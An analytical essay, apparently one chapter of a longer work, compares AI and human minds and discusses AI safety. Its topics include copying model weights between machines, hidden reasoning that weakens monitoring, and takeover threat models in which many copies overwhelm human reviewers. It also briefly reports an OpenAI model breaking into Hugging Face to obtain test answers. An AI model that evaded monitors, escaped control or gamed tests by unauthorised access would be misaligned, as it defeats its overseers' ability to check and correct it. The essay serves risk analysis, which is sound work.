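When copies of an AI system share what they learn, only one might have to learn a dangerous skill for all of them to have it. A safety correction can spread in the same way if someone controls all the copies.

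### A working memory of several books

By 2025, several commercial models could take in about a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) at a time. In the standard design, each layer of the network compares every token with all the earlier ones, or about 500 billion pairs for a million tokens. Later layers can combine the results into larger groups. A person can keep only about four chunks of information in mind at once.

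The figure for a model's input measures how much text is available to it at once, which is not quite the same as the few items a person can actively combine. A model may find any sentence in ten books and still fail to infer what five of those sentences imply together. Genewein and colleagues list very long inputs as another weakness of current models. A fairer comparison would be to test a model on Halford's five-way interactions, and then on six-way and seven-way ones, without letting it write anything down.

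Even an imperfect memory of this size could matter for security. A system that held a company's contracts, software and staff rota in memory at once might find a weakness that no employee could see, because each employee knows only one part. The company could use the same ability to find the weakness first.

### Moving between machines

A model's parameters are numbers, so any computer with enough power and memory can run it. *The New World*, a set of teaching notes, puts the speed of a wired network at about a billion bits a second. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up four trillion bits. Sending it would therefore take

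4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Models with public parameters already run on computers around the world, and their developers cannot recall them. Companies keep the parameters of their most capable models private and decide where those models run. Genewein and colleagues suggest that future systems might move while running or spread their parts over different kinds of hardware.

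Switching off one computer would not stop a system with a copy elsewhere, but the copy would need suitable hardware to run on. Sotala estimated that a digital mind with access to as many computers as the largest known network of hijacked machines could run 12,000 copies of itself. The estimate assumed that each copy needed 10¹³ operations a second and that personal computers would become a hundred times faster. Together those machines would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they could not run even one copy at normal speed if a mind needed 10¹⁸, the lowest figure Sotala gives for an upload. The amount of hardware a mind needs therefore strongly affects how easily it could escape control.

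### Lawrence's narrow channel

A person who tried to dictate those four trillion bits would need about 3,800 years. Neil Lawrence thinks that this slowness shaped human intelligence. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, traced the fundamental difference between people and machines to what he called the embodiment factor, the ratio of what a mind can communicate to what it can compute. (Genewein and colleagues turn the ratio upside down, so that people have the high figure.)

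One bit is the information in a coin toss. According to the course notes *R255*, an average English word carries about 12 bits, so someone speaking 167 words a minute communicates about 2,000. Lawrence compares this with Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French writer who was almost completely paralysed and dictated a book by blinking. Bauby managed a word every two minutes, or six bits a minute. Lawrence (2026) gives these figures:

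| | Computer | Person | Bauby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits communicated per minute | billions | 2,000 | 6 |
| Billions of calculations per second | about 100 | a billion | a billion |
| Embodiment, expressed as a time | 20 minutes | 5 billion years | 15 trillion years |

The times in the last row reflect how long each would take to communicate what it computes. As a rough check, if each calculation counts as one bit, a brain that makes 10¹⁸ calculations in a second would need 5 × 10¹⁴ minutes, or about a billion years, to report them at 2,000 bits a minute. Lawrence's figure of five billion years is of a similar size. The figure for Bauby is about nine times larger than the two communication rates imply, so these numbers are only rough guides.

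Nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, either. Sotala cites one estimate that running a human-level mind would take only 10¹¹ a second. Even at that rate, reporting one second of the mind's work would take about 95 years, compared with 20 minutes for the computer's.

Lawrence argues that people form abstractions because they can communicate only a small part of what they think. A baker can't describe the position of every lump of flour, so she says "the batter is too thick" and relies on her assistant to work out the rest, which he can do only if he understands both baking and the baker well. A machine could send another machine every measurement of the batter and might never need the concept "too thick".

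Language models can use human abstractions because they learn them from human text, but this doesn't establish whether they would form good new ones where human writing has none.

Things other than communication also force a mind to abstract. The historical model Talkie learned from 20 tokens of text per parameter, far too many to store word for word, so it had to find patterns. Without definitions, a mathematician's proofs would be impossibly long, no matter how fast the mathematician could communicate. Lawrence therefore gives a better reason to expect machines to form different abstractions than to expect them to form none.

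Lawrence also described machine intelligence as a "System Zero" that could influence people's behaviour without their noticing, and he thought people should fear intelligence that is not sentient. Such influence would require a lot of data about people and a fast way to use it, but no concepts beyond their understanding. A separate danger is that AI systems might communicate with each other in internal numbers that people couldn't easily read, instead of in words.

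### Reasoning that never appears in text

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, as a student does on paper. The text helps the model build on earlier results and lets people or a monitoring AI see what the model is planning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has found that monitoring is becoming a weaker safeguard. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

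One of AISI's tests rated mathematics problems by how long they would take strong competition students. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, problems that would take these students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test could do the same only for problems that would take them about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the longest tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning probably take 15 to 40 minutes, though they could take anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

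In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become even harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but denies that this was intentional.

A person who tried to solve a 40-minute problem without paper would soon lose track of the intermediate results. Astra's performance may therefore be the best sign so far that an AI system can hold and combine more than a person can. It is not evidence that the system has concepts people lack, because the mathematics was at the level of student competitions and the hidden steps could have been ordinary.

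A model's hidden steps can cause a safety problem even if people could easily understand them, because a monitor can miss a plan that the model didn't write down. Monitors can still examine the model's actions, and researchers can look inside its network with probes, as they did with AlphaZero. But probes find only concepts that people already know to look for.

### Plans people cannot foresee or recognise

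A novice cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program. Anyone who could always predict them would play at least as well by making the same moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, treats this as one case of a wider problem. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or say with confidence what it can and cannot do.

How well people can predict a smarter agent depends on the setting. A novice playing against a chess program can't predict where it will move its queen but knows that it won't knock over the board. An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than people if it searches among options they rarely consider.

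In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that people don't and uses them in plans that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over some surfaces would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not unless someone explained it or switched the machine on.

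People today easily understand air conditioners, so the example does not require concepts beyond human reach. Deutsch could accept it and still maintain that people can understand anything. To stay safe, however, people would have to understand a dangerous plan before it worked, and taking 50 years to understand it would be too slow.

According to Sotala, people tend to imagine other minds as human, even when told not to, so they might confidently rule out things an AI system is likely to do.

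Yudkowsky accepts that greater intelligence does not always make an agent impossible to contain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person can also play perfectly. But every game takes place in a larger world, and an agent that could affect that world would have more options than the rules allow.

People who cannot predict a plan may still be able to predict its result. A chess novice facing an expert knows who will win and can decline to play. An unfamiliar plan may also need familiar materials. A visitor from the present who tried to build an air conditioner in the 11th century would need metal pipes, a compressor and a source of power, and the neighbours would notice the workshop even if they did not understand the machine.

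### Limits on any mind

Sceptics reply that no mind can escape the limits of physics, resources and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues agree that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. For example, the speed of light limits how quickly it could send information, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

Those physical limits are too distant to be very reassuring. Sotala cites an estimate that one kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is 10²² times the figure for a brain in Lawrence's table.

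Other limits are much closer, such as the time that experiments and construction take. Imperfect measurements also limit prediction. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster.

Some mathematical limits are proven. No program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, and a superintelligence could not change that. Other limits depend on unproven assumptions, such as the belief that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Even a proven limit often applies only to the worst case, and many problems are much easier in practice.

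As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, general limits are little help in predicting whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. They are even less help in predicting whether it could defeat people. Magnus Carlsen does not need to play perfect chess to beat an amateur, and an AI system would not need to approach the limits of physics to outdo human institutions. However, the need for experiments and resources gives people more time to notice a dangerous project and more opportunities to interrupt it.

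### Many copies or an unforeseeable plan

A threat model describes how harm could come about and what it would require. One such model requires only speed and many copies, and a human strategist could have thought of every step in it. Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with people's and can run a million copies of itself, each about as capable as a skilled worker. The copies work day and night, share what they learn, earn money and gradually gain access to important computers and institutions.

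People could understand each action but could not keep up with them all. If every copy took one action a minute, there would be 1.44 billion actions a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each, for eight hours a day, could check 2,880, so checking everything would take 500,000 reviewers. This problem already exists on a smaller scale. Mills cites an investigation of an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, an online AI library, to get the answers to a test. One researcher concluded that AI agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without the help of more AI.

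One objection is that companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, so a large group of AI systems would be nothing new. Sotala replies that human organisations become less efficient as they grow and that smaller interest groups can take them over. AI copies that share a goal might avoid both problems. Sotala also warns against considering only a sudden takeover, because digital minds could remain fairly weak for years before better hardware or software changed the balance of power.

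The other threat model depends on a plan that people cannot foresee or recognise. The plan might need only one system and few visible resources, but the system would have to know something important that people did not. It would also have to get a complicated plan right with little practice, since experiments take time and might attract attention. Reviewing each action would not help much if reviewers could not recognise the danger. It would be safer to restrict what the system can affect, for example by letting it suggest recipes but not order chemicals.

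The threat from many copies is better supported, because AI systems already have most of the features it depends on. Deutsch's argument does not rule it out, because even if people can understand anything that a machine can, they cannot read a billion reports a day.

Whether AI differs from human intelligence in structure matters more for the defence. If AI systems only think faster and in greater numbers, people could use other AI systems to review their work and then check a sample of those reviews themselves. If a system can form plans that people cannot recognise as dangerous, only a reviewer with similar abilities could judge them, and people could not independently check that reviewer's judgement. Unwritten reasoning weakens the defence in both cases, because it can hide plans that people would recognise as dangerous as well as plans they would not.

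### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

The Riemann hypothesis came up in debates about AI risk long before Claude and Alpöge proved it. Williams recalls a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI agent asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The actual proof required nothing like that. This is only slightly reassuring, because Bostrom described an agent that pursued its goal without restraint, while Claude worked with a mathematician who set the direction at first.

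Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the product would not be an immediate threat, but the same process might soon make something that was. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

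Yudkowsky also argued that earlier results could have come from AI solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. That is a fair point, since it rules out choosing the sign afterwards, but it does not show that the sign was a good one.

Williams says that mathematical skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But Williams notes that improving AI models involves similar mathematics, so the proof could be an early sign of faster progress.

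How much the proof should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that skill in mathematics carries over to acting in the world. If they would have given the proof a 60% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't, they should raise their estimate to about 67%. If they thought the proof was equally likely either way, they should stay at 50%.

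*Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) argues for some optimism because AI systems became capable of superhuman research before they could act independently across the real world. Snider agrees that AI may soon make similar leaps in AI research, but considers this order lucky. Companies were training models for both abilities, so nobody planned it. The order could help if people use the research to make later systems safer, but it offers little protection if the research mainly makes those systems arrive sooner.

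Yudkowsky's phrase "anything you can definitely test" narrows the disagreement to whether dangerous skills are easy to test. Lean can test a proof more quickly and exactly than anything can test a wedding plan. Some dangerous skills are also easy to test, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI system found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could let ordinary users gain powers they should not have. The system also drafted repairs. This is strong evidence that AI is already capable beyond mathematics, in areas that matter for security.

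Running a company or winning political support is harder to practise, because results take months and depend partly on luck. Researchers could test Yudkowsky's expectation by training models only on tasks with quick, exact checks and then having them run simulated businesses for a year. If the models improved at business as much as at mathematics, the Riemann proof would look like a much more serious warning.
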